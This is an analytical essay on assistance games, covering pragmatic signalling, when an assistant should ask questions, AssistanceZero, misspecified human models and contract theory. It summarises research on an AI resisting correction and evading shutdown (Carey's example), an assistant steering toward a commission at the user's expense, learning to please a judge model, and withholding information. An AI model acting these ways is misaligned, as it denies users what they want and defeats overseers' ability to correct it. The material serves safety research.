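In their cooking task, a person can signal what she wants by doing nothing. She and a robot prepare a meal together, and on each turn each of them adds one ingredient or none. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, while soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In the best pair of policies, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich starts by waiting. Waiting wastes a turn, but it tells the robot that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes if she had wanted soup. Adding bread or meat would have been consistent with either meal. With these policies,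 the two made the right meal every time. When the human acted as if she were alone and the robot interpreted her actions that way, they failed up to half the time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, proved that without any teaching, a human's greater rationality makes her easier to read only up to a point. If a robot treats her as acting alone, there can be a limit to what it can infer, however rational she is.

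In the example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who work at Princeton, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both of the remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone who wants A has to place her block at the side. Someone who wants B and ignores the robot has no reason to prefer either position, so she chooses the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for A, Bayes' rule gives

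P(A | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is 0.2, the result is one third. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If she had put her own block on top, she would have ruled out A herself. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get shape A whatever she does.

The ceiling disappears if each player takes the other into account. If the robot sometimes makes mistakes, but makes fewer when the signal is clear, a person who wants B does slightly better by placing her block on top, because the robot cannot mistake that for A. If she always does so, a block at the side can only mean A. A robot that follows this reasoning becomes certain of the shape after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot corrigible, since the person can always steer it to the outcome she wants. They prove that one round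 of this reasoning reaches the best pair of policies whenever each objective has its own signals and signalling does not reduce the reward. They tested this in a simulation of the block task. The robot's certainty holds only in the limit of a perfectly rational human, so a careless builder would leave it with some doubt.

The homeowner would say "quiet" whether she wanted silence or plain walls, which is an extreme case of the same problem. If she knew that the assistant would take "quiet" to mean silence, she could say "plain" when she wanted plain walls. An assistant that expected her to do this would then take "quiet" as proof that she wanted silence, and she would get 1, with nothing subtracted for a conversation. This requires both of them to have the same expectations about how she chooses her words, which is a strong assumption.

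### What a question is worth

In the basic example, the assistant knows that the word tells it nothing. It can act at once or ask, at a cost c:

Act at once: max(0.6, 0.4) = 0.6  
Ask, then act: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − c = 1 − c

With c at 0.1, asking is worth the same 0.9 as before, and it remains the better choice as long as a question lowers the payoff by less than 0.4. More generally, if p is the probability of the likelier meaning, the assistant should ask when c is below 1 − p. After the complaint about traffic, which raised p to 0.82, a question could add at most 0.18 to the expected payoff before subtracting c, so the assistant still asks. If p were above 0.9, it would act without asking.

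The assistant doesn't need a rule about asking, because it shares the homeowner's payoff and doesn't know what produces it, which already gives it a reason to ask. It can also use the calculation to decide which questions to skip, since a question has value only if some answer would change what the assistant does. For example, no answer about the homeowner's favourite colour of panel would lead the assistant to choose the plain finish, so asking would only reduce the payoff by 0.1.

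*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into assistants that run on language models. In its version of the game, messages count as actions, and the reward includes penalties for making the user read questions, write answers or receive the wrong help. Users can set the size of these penalties. The method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to possible questions and estimates how well the assistant could act after each answer. The assistant asks a question only if the expected result, after penalties, is better than acting now.

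In a test where assistants had to work out a user's preferences for household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions the more they reasoned. The users were also language models, so the results don't show how much real people would mind the questions.

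Asking isn't always best, even when the assistant is unsure. In another test, users could correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR often calculated that asking a question gained nothing over answering and waiting for the correction. Likewise, suppose the assistant in the bedroom example first shows the homeowner a picture of the panels, and having to reject it lowers the value to her by k. She will need to reject it with probability 0.4, so this plan has an expected value of 1 − 0.4k, which is better than asking if k is below 0.25. That is probably true of rejecting a picture, but k would be higher if she had to have the panels torn out.

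Other researchers give the machine a separate reason to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a training method with an extra reward for clarifying questions, based on how much the user's reply improves another model's prediction of the correct answer. This may well be a practical way to train a machine to ask. But the designer has to decide how much the extra reward should count, whereas in an assistance game the payoff itself determines the value of a question.

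### AssistanceZero

Most early assistance games had about ten possible objectives or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake. They cannot talk, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the human builds.

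PPO, a widely used algorithm for learning by trial and error, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn what the person wanted and what to do about it at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The search procedure comes from AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

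Training required a simulated partner, so the team recorded 18 building sessions with five people and made a human model that combined imitation of their moves with planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One learned to predict a builder's next move without seeing the plan, much as an autocomplete tool predicts code. The other had further training, known as supervised fine-tuning, on recordings of an expert human assistant. These are the results with the simulated partner on houses that did not appear in training:

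| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human assistant 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it would remove the rest. The reward has no term for corrections, but the assistant can draw conclusions from them as it can from any other action.

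This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, although 16 people is a small sample. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues thought that method would be hard to apply here because a rater cannot easily judge a single action, such as one step to the left. They sketch how an assistance game might replace it for language models. Chat messages would be the actions, one model would simulate a person with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

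### What the common payoff adds and excludes

Conversation theory describes how the homeowner and her assistant come to agree on "quiet", but it has no way to judge whether the agreement was worth the trouble. An assistance game does, because it includes a measure of success, J, and a penalty for each question. Pask's learners talked until each could reproduce the topic. The assistant in an assistance game stops asking when the benefit of another answer wouldn't outweigh the penalty for asking, which may be long before it understands everything the homeowner has in mind. For example, the Minecraft assistant can dig out a foundation inside the human's outline while it still knows very little about the house.

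All this depends on the common payoff. Suppose the assistant receives the homeowner's payoff, including the cost of any conversation, plus a commission k on panels. If k is more than 1, it will install panels even when it knows that she wants plain walls. A smaller commission can still stop it from asking what she wants. An assistant that installs panels at once expects 0.6 + k. If it asks first and then gives her what she wants, it expects 0.9 + 0.6k, because it will sell panels only six times in ten. Asking is therefore worse for the assistant once k exceeds 0.75. With a commission between 0.75 and 1, it installs panels without asking, even though it would install the plain finish if it knew that she wanted one.

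Laidlaw and colleagues found a related danger when they tried to improve PPO's performance by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

Defenders of the common payoff have a good reply to the commission example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that economists need a theory of conflicting interests because the agents they study are people, who have desires of their own. A machine has whatever objective its designer gives it. On this view, AI misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward could program it in. Since nobody can write it down in advance, the machine should have the person's reward as its objective and learn the details from her.

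The reply shows that a designer could leave out the commission, but a travel site that earns money from sponsored flights has a reason to keep it in.

A machine also won't necessarily pursue the reward its designer chose for it. The designer of a neural network chooses the training reward, but the network learns whatever behaviour the training produces. In Minecraft, PPO had the correct common payoff and learned to do almost nothing. It lacked skill rather than having a rival objective, but the result shows that specifying a payoff correctly doesn't ensure that a machine will act on it. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) argues similarly that, for systems that sort cases into classes, the incentives that match a correctly specified human objective in theory may not be the best ones for training. If a language model acted as the judge, as in the proposal for chatbots, an assistant could also learn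 to satisfy the judge instead of the person.

Good test results would not show which objective a machine had acquired. AssistanceZero normally chooses its moves by planning with an explicit estimate of the shared reward. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned the planning off and let the network act on what it had learned from earlier planning, the pair completed 80.2% of the house, compared with 79.8% with planning. The scores were almost the same even though only one version was calculating what would serve the person. An assistant with a different objective that usually led to the same moves could have scored just as well.

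In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the designer does not know whether the AI is aligned. The designer must make one choice for both cases, so compares options by their worst and best results. In the bedroom example, this comparison gives the homeowner a reason to hesitate before explaining what she means. If she says nothing more, she can expect 0.6 from a friendly assistant, which installs panels, and 0.4 from a hostile one, which installs the plain finish because it is more likely to be wrong. If she explains, she gets 0.9 from a friendly assistant but −0.1 from a hostile one, which then knows exactly what to avoid.

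## What an assistance game assumes about meaning

In an assistance game, the human and the assistant pursue the same objective, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant treats her words and actions as evidence about that objective. An assistant that shares a homeowner's payoff can still install the wrong thing if it misreads her. Before the assistant can use this evidence, its designer has to specify which objectives she might have, which features of the world those objectives can depend on, and how likely she is to say or do a given thing under each one.

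The list of objectives, Θ, has two members in the bedroom example. If she really wants a room with no trace of work in it, her objective is not on the list, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so nothing she says can raise this one. Suppose she remarks that the room feels like an office. The assistant estimates that people who want plain walls would say this 2% of the time, and people who want silence 1% of the time. Then

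P(plain | remark) = (0.4 × 0.02) / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.57.

Neither meaning explains the remark well. But their probabilities must add up to one, so the assistant leans towards plain walls and leaves the desk where it is.

Designers who need many objectives usually describe each outcome by a few features and treat an objective as a set of weights on them. For the bedroom, the features might be how much sound the walls absorb and how plain they look. Even a very long list of objectives can cover a narrow range of things. The Minecraft assistant faced more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives, but every one was an arrangement of blocks.

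*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain which utility function the person has, but never whether a utility function is the right way to describe her values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values cannot be measured against one another. If he was right, a homeowner who cares about both silence and beauty may have no true rate of exchange between them for the assistant to discover. A defender of the model could reply that she still has to choose a wall, and the assistant only needs to know which one. That seems right for a single choice between two walls, but less so when the assistant must extrapolate to rooms she has never considered.

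### When the assistant misjudges how she talks

The remaining assumption is the human model, which links objectives to words and acts. In the basic example, the homeowner says "quiet" whichever thing she means, and an assistant that knows this will ask. Suppose instead that the assistant wrongly believes that people who want acoustic quiet say "quiet" 90% of the time and people who want a plain look say it 10% of the time. When it hears the word, it calculates

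P(acoustic | "quiet") = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93.

By this calculation, a question could add only 0.07, less than the 0.1 deducted for asking, so the assistant installs panels without asking. Panels are the right choice 60% of the time, the same as if she had said nothing. Her expected value is 0.6, but it would have been 0.9 if the assistant had asked.

A smaller error would have the same effect. The assistant stops asking once its confidence passes 90%, which happens if it thinks "quiet" is more than six times as likely from someone who wants silence as from someone who doesn't. Repetition makes the error worse, because people often repeat a word when they suspect they've been misunderstood. An assistant that counts the second "quiet" as fresh evidence would go from 93% to 99% sure that the person wants silence.

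*Game-to-Real Gap* (2026), a study of games on networks, describes a similar failure in general terms. Each player plans for the game it believes it is playing. If those beliefs differ, the players' combined actions may not be an equilibrium, and the result can be worse than any of them predicted. In the homeowner example, the assistant expects 0.93, and a homeowner who thinks she has spoken clearly expects 1.

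Researchers disagree about how far this should count against pragmatic assistants, which assume that a person chooses her words and acts to inform them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the worry that such assistants are more sensitive to a wrong model of the person. They answer that, however accurate the model is, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does and so gives her more control over the result. Their block-building game supports this, since a robot that read her moves literally could end up building the same shape whatever she did. But she can use this control only if she knows how the robot will respond to each act. If an assistant takes "quiet" to mean silence and "plain" to mean plain walls, a homeowner who knows this gets the right room every time, while one who says "quiet" for both gets it 60% of the time.

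### Errors that correction does not reach

If the homeowner objects when the panels arrive, a machine that is unsure of her objective has a reason to listen. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this reason can disappear if the designer has made a mistake in the reward function or the starting probabilities.

In Carey's example, a human recommends actions and the machine decides whether to follow the recommendations. A hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action has a reward of 1, and a risky one has a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the machine's reward function has a sign error, so it assigns the risky action 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, even if it infers θ perfectly from her objections.

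The machine is faulty and θ is 1 with probability 0.05. In every other case the human can get at most 2, so the expected value of the game is at most

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding a shutdown command does not help if the machine can decide whether to obey it. When Carey hard-coded the machine to obey, the human could get an expected payoff of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the machine ignored her. Even this failed when the machine could avoid the states in which she could give the order. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small override module that is simple enough to verify and still works when other parts of the system contain serious errors.

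He also describes a machine that puts things in the wrong categories. Under one proposed safeguard, a machine follows human orders for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them, and acts on its own only if the predictions are good. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the machine records both as the same action and performs the worse one whenever it acts on its own. It predicts perfectly during the trial, then does the wrong thing indefinitely. A design assistant could fail this way if it recorded fabric-covered panels and bare foam under the single entry "panels". After a customer had chosen the fabric-covered ones a hundred times, the assistant would be certain that she wanted panels, but it might order bare foam.

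### Common interest without a common code

A common payoff gives two players a reason to agree on a code, but it doesn't determine which one. Suppose the homeowner can hold up a red card or a blue card, and neither has any prior meaning. Red could stand for silence and blue for plain walls, or the other way round, and either code would get her the right room every time. If she and the assistant each adopt one of these codes at random, they will match half the time, and when they don't, every room will be wrong. Their expected payoff is therefore 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 they would get if the assistant ignored the cards. With ten cards and ten objectives, there are more than 3.6 million perfect codes, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another.

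People often settle such questions by teaching newcomers what everyone else already does. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compares people with AI agents in a card game where partners give each other hints. Human players teach a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to ask her partner to play another, in a position they agreed on beforehand. In one group of 484 human plays, 286 followed a hint about another card. The agents, which played with copies of themselves, rarely responded to hints this way. Someone who knew the rules and wanted to win could still misread a finesse, because the rules don't mention it.

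### Building a code from nothing

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied how quickly two players with a common payoff can learn to work together when they start without a shared code. In each of the game's T rounds, the human sees her current preference, θ, and acts. The assistant sees her act but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the assistant can see. Preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play, because guaranteeing how quickly the players learn is not possible in general if preferences can react to what they do.

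A human policy assigns an act to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns a response to each act. A pair of policies therefore works as a code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret,

R = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned),

where "best" means best in hindsight and α is the share of that reward the players are trying to match. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

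They set α at 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect. The difficulty is easiest to see when the human's acts serve only as signals. Suppose she has five signals and a hundred possible preferences, and each response the assistant can make would satisfy some of them. The best code uses the five responses that together satisfy the most preferences. Finding those five is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which has the same limit. The limit would also apply if one planner controlled both players, so it does not come from the players failing to understand each other.

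The players can reach this benchmark without prior agreement, with regret of about T^(3/4). The human uses a planning algorithm to choose a pair of policies, which it changes only about √T times. For each of her acts, the assistant runs a separate learning process that tracks which responses have worked well, and it has to relearn them whenever her policy changes. Relearning adds regret of about the square root of the product of T and the number of changes, or √(T × √T), which is T^(3/4).

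Regret falls to about T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on a mapping from sequences of human acts to assistant policies and on a random string of acts to serve as an alert. When the planning algorithm changes the policies, the human plays the alert and then the sequence for the assistant's new policy, which the assistant adopts without experimenting. In a game of 10,000 rounds with two acts and two responses, the alert takes 27 acts and the policy takes two. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on T^(1/2).

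For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(1/2) is 100, although the full bounds include logarithms and terms for the number of acts and responses. Both are upper bounds on the regret of particular algorithms, so the difference between them doesn't show how much regret comes from lacking a code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players could achieve T^(1/2) without the shared mapping. If they could, starting without a code would not raise the power of T in the bound.

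The theorems show that a common payoff and enough practice can produce a working code. In the slower version, the assistant needs to know only which responses it can make and what reward followed each one, without a human model or a list of objectives. In the bedroom example, the assistant would have to install something, find out exactly how much the homeowner liked it, and repeat this thousands of times. She would also have to run the planning algorithm. A firm with many customers might come closer to these conditions, but only if they used words in much the same way.

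The shared mapping also does not give the assistant what Pask would have called understanding. It specifies how to respond to each act, but not what the human wants or why that response suits her. If she acquired a new preference, the assistant could not work out a suitable response from the mapping.

### Acts that mean different things under different conventions

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether a machine that fully shared a person's objective would ever keep information from her in a game where each sees only part of the world. They define interference as an action that leaves her less informed than another available action would, when both have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

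In one example, a user who wants to install a program asks the assistant for a list of the available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can tell her only by removing entries from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version she picks from the list will work.

Whether the assistant has withheld information depends on what the user knows about its policy. She learns less from the shorter list than from the full one if she doesn't know why versions are missing, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which ones are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy. They prove that the best policies in some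 games require the first kind, but that every game has a best pair of policies without the second.

A missing entry therefore carries meaning, but the user needs to know the code to interpret it. If the assistant gives the homeowner a catalogue with no plain finishes, her walls may be too damp for them, the supplier may have run out, or the assistant may earn more on panels.

Another example shows how strange an optimal code can be. A user is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. She has a mild preference about the brand of processor and a strong one about whether a computer is built for graphics chips, and the assistant would benefit later from knowing the strong one. It can disguise one of the computers as a graphics machine and watch what she picks. Without the disguise, she could reveal the strong preference by choosing one brand if she likes graphics chips and the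 other if she doesn't. Both plans can be optimal, but the second requires her to ignore her preference between the brands and use a signal that she and the assistant have somehow agreed on, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

They also prove that neither trick is needed if the two sides can exchange messages instantly and effortlessly and the human plays optimally. They caution that in practice communication takes time and effort, and each side will sometimes fail to understand the other.

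Limited attention gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A short summary tells her which setting is better, and a full manual also tells her by how much. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the options look close in value. With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0, and their formula gives her choice an expected value of about 3.93. With the manual, she sometimes compares 1 with 0 and makes more mistakes when she does, so the expected value is about 3.86. The conclusion depends entirely on this model of how people make mistakes, because a user who was careful about small differences would lose nothing by reading the manual.

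### Repairs to the human model

Researchers have tried several approaches to relaxing these assumptions. Pask's teachback offers a way to compare these approaches, because the listener must reconstruct what the speaker meant and the speaker must check the result.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that people act on a simplified picture of their situation, called a construal. For example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

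Their remedy is to infer the reward R and the construal T̃ together from the path ζ that a person takes:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

They also derived an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, to the mismatch between the person's picture and the world, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards. The last factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9, so the possible loss is much greater when future rewards count for more.

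Rane and colleagues tested the idea in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers didn't notice. One walker preferred a pink goal but, without the shortcuts, could reach it in only one maze out of three. A program that inferred only rewards had high confidence that she preferred the yellow goal. A program that also inferred construals correctly identified the pink goal as her preference. When 100 people watched the same paths, their judgements were much closer to the second program's.

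The method would help with a homeowner who asks for thick curtains because she has never heard of acoustic panels. But it contains no teachback. The program watches and infers, and never shows Alice its picture of the town for her to correct. It also chooses only among construals that a designer has listed, so unlisted concepts are a problem for it, just as unlisted objectives are for an assistance game.

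A later position paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to Pask. It argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values, and that using the same words is not enough. One of its examples is an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. Another comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and pointing does not show which. The paper argues that people fine-tune shared concepts by interacting, and that AI systems should be able to do the same.

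They suggest tracking this process with measures such as complexity matching, which estimates how much information two systems exchange. In an earlier experiment, it rose in friendly conversations and fell in arguments. But friends can misunderstand each other pleasantly for a long time, and people in an argument may know exactly what the other means, so complexity matching is a doubtful test of understanding, whereas teachback would test the concept directly.

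*Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) describes how speakers in ordinary conversation use clarifications, self-corrections and requests to explain to repair their common ground, the information they take each other to share. If Alice says she saw John at the library, and Bob's reply happens to reveal that he assumes John was studying, she can tell him that John was reading a novel. In teachback, the listener has to reveal his assumptions whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

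### Learning objectives from language

A machine can also learn more about a person's objective from her language than from her choices. Someone who books an expensive JetBlue flight might like JetBlue or expensive flights, but if she asks for "the JetBlue flight", she probably cares about the airline. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea with a model that assumes a speaker chooses her words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe her general preferences.

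"Inferring Rewards from Language in Context" uses 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one person described flights to another. The speaker's preferences were weights on eight fixed features, such as airline and price. In the main test, the model had to use what it had learned to pick the speaker's best flight from new sets of three. It was right 59.1% of the time. A version that considered only which flight each message referred to was right 52.8% of the time, and guessing would give 33%. Perfect knowledge of three of the eight features, and nothing about the rest, would give 60.2%. The test games were the 91 in which the human pairs had scored highest, so results with less articulate speakers might be worse.

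This approach corrects the human model, because Lin and colleagues trained theirs on what people actually wrote. A design assistant trained on enough real requests would learn that people also say "quiet" when they want plain walls. Its confidence would fall back to 0.6, so it would ask the user.

The game that produced the data included something like teachback. The human assistant could book a flight, and if it was the wrong one, the speaker had to describe the right one. But the model only received recorded messages, and Lin and colleagues left for later work the problem of learning when to ask. Their test on new flights checks whether the model can apply what it has learned, as a good teachback would. However, the researchers marked the answers using preferences they had assigned to the speaker, whereas in real use the traveller would have to mark them.

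Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared instructions with descriptions. If you are teaching someone to pick mushrooms, "Pick the spotted red one" is an instruction, while a statement of how good or bad blue mushrooms tend to be is a description. In their simulations, instructions worked better when the listener would make only one or two choices under supervision, and descriptions worked better when it would make many choices alone. The homeowner could likewise tell the assistant to install panels, or tell it that noise bothers her and colour doesn't. The description would also help it choose a door.

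Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic listener infers which rewards would lead a speaker to say what she said. They acknowledge that it will misinterpret her if its model of her is wrong. To reduce this risk, they have it jointly infer her rewards and how far ahead she is thinking, but it doesn't check these inferences with her. It also assumes that both sides know what the words refer to. In a footnote, they cite existing methods for learning these references or allowing for uncertainty about them, and leave combining these methods with their model to future work.

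### Adding what the designer left out

The listener recognizes six mushroom features, and a speaker can describe only those. If the deadly mushrooms were the ones with a bitter smell, she couldn't say so. To learn a new feature from her, a machine would first have to detect that its existing features don't explain what she says or does.

Bayesian updating discards a useful clue here. When the homeowner remarked that the room felt like an office, the remark had a total probability of only 0.014 under the assistant's two hypotheses. Rescaling removed that low figure and left the assistant with a modest preference for plain walls. A better assistant could treat a very low total as a sign that its hypotheses were missing something. But almost any particular sentence is improbable, so the assistant would have to compare the remark's probability with what its model predicts for ordinary remarks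 of the same kind.

A simple form of teachback gives a clearer signal, and it works even for the assistant with the wrong human model. Suppose that assistant is 93% sure that she wants silence and considers showing her a picture of the panels first. This again lowers her payoff by k only if she has to reject the picture. The assistant estimates that showing the picture is worth about 1 − 0.07k, compared with 0.93 for installing the panels immediately, so it will show the picture whenever k is less than 1. The true value of showing it is still 1 − 0.4k, or 0.96 if k is 0.1.

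The overconfident assistant skips the question because it expects to lose 0.1 by asking for an answer it thinks it already has. It shows the picture because it expects that she will almost never need to reject it. If looking at the picture also took effort worth more than about 0.07, the assistant would not show it either.

The assistant could then show her the plain finish, and she might reject both. In that case, neither objective on its list is right. It could ask her what a quiet room looks like and draw her answer for her to correct. But if she wants an empty corner where the desk used to be, the assistant would still need a way to add that objective to its list.

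## Contracts and mechanisms for objectives that diverge

An assistance game assumes a common payoff, whereas economists usually begin with two parties who understand each other's words but want different things. In their standard model, a principal delegates a task to an agent who has his own interests or information. If she cannot see what he does, the model has hidden action, which results in moral hazard, meaning that he does less than she would like. If he knows something she doesn't, the model has hidden information, which can lead to adverse selection, meaning that the terms she offers attract the people she least wants to deal with. The names "moral hazard" and "adverse selection" come from insurance, where an insured driver may take less care and a bad driver has more reason to buy a policy.

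### Paying for care that the client cannot see

Suppose a contractor can do a job carefully or carelessly. Care costs him 0.2 and raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9. His client sees only whether the job succeeded. She offers a fixed payment w and a bonus b for success, and he could earn 0 elsewhere. He will take care only if

w + 0.9b − 0.2 ≥ w + 0.5b, which means b ≥ 0.5.

This is the incentive constraint, and a contract that satisfies it is incentive compatible. He also has to be willing to take the job, which gives the participation constraint:

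w + 0.9b − 0.2 ≥ 0.

With b at 0.5, the participation constraint becomes w ≥ −0.25. The client can therefore set w at −0.25, so that he receives 0.25 if the job succeeds and owes her 0.25 if it fails. On average he earns 0.2, which exactly covers the cost of his care.

If he has no money to pay a fine, or the law forbids one, w cannot be negative, a constraint economists call limited liability. He then receives 0.5 with probability 0.9, which leaves him an expected 0.25 after the cost of his care. The client cannot reclaim this by reducing the bonus, because with a smaller bonus he would stop taking care.

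The principal may decide that care is too expensive. If success is worth 1 to her, care adds 0.4 in value and costs only 0.2. But she keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 if she pays the bonus, and 0.5 if she pays nothing and accepts careless work. She would pay for care only if success were worth at least 1.125 to her.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the general method for any number of actions and outcomes. The principal works out the cheapest contract that would induce each action, then picks the action that leaves her with the most. By convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would settle the choice. No contract can induce an action if some mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities at a lower cost to the agent. For example,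 the principal cannot induce extra care that takes effort but doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes.

### What to measure

Fines can solve the contractor's problem because he is risk-neutral, caring only about his average pay. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a principal gains nothing by monitoring such an agent, and Holmström (1979) therefore studied an agent who dislikes risk. Paying this agent by results exposes him to bad luck, for which he wants compensation, so the principal has a reason to look for better evidence of what he did.

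Under Holmström's informativeness principle, pay should depend on any signal that reveals something about the agent's effort beyond what the contract's other measures reveal, even if the signal doesn't otherwise matter to the principal. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard this as perhaps the most robust result about moral hazard, although its original proof relied on a shortcut that checks only that the agent wouldn't gain from a small change in effort.

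The same idea helps with a contractor who cannot pay fines. Suppose the client can inspect a hidden joint, which is sound with probability 0.9 if he took care and 0.1 if he didn't, whether or not the job succeeds. If she pays only when the job succeeds and the joint is sound, he collects with probability 0.81 if he took care and 0.05 otherwise. A bonus of about 0.263 is now enough to make him take care, and he keeps about 0.013 instead of 0.25. If the inspection is cheap, she will now prefer to pay for care.

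More measurement can also do harm. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure well. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the principal may do better to pay a fixed wage even when she can measure part of the work well. Rasmusen gives the example of a salesman who will spend no time helping his colleagues because his pay depends on his sales. The employer might do better to drop the sales-based pay. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described how he moved from models of pay for performance to models in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments.

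A principal may not know every action the agent could take. A simple contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the value he creates can still guarantee her a minimum payoff. Suppose his share is a tenth, and she knows of one action that would leave him with 0.1 after costs. He will choose another action only if it leaves him with at least as much, so that action must produce a value of at least 1, of which she keeps at least 0.9. Dütting and colleagues report a theorem by Gabriel Carroll that no other kind of contract gives a better guarantee when the agent may have unknown actions.

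The best share is also easier to learn by trial and error than the best set of separate payments. Over 10,000 rounds, the total loss from learning the best share is about 464, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten possible outcomes and a separate payment for each, the corresponding figure is at least 4,642. But paying someone a share of the value requires a way for both parties to measure it, and there is no such measure for how well a bedroom suits its owner.

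### The commission and the bonus

Suppose now that the design assistant gets 0.2 from a room that matches what the homeowner meant, perhaps because satisfied customers come back, and a commission of 0.3 on panels. She talks with it, at the usual cost of 0.1, until it understands her perfectly. Its payoffs are then:

| She meant | It installs panels | It installs the plain finish |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustically quiet | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0 |
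| Visually plain | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The assistant installs panels in both cases, which again leaves her with 0.5.

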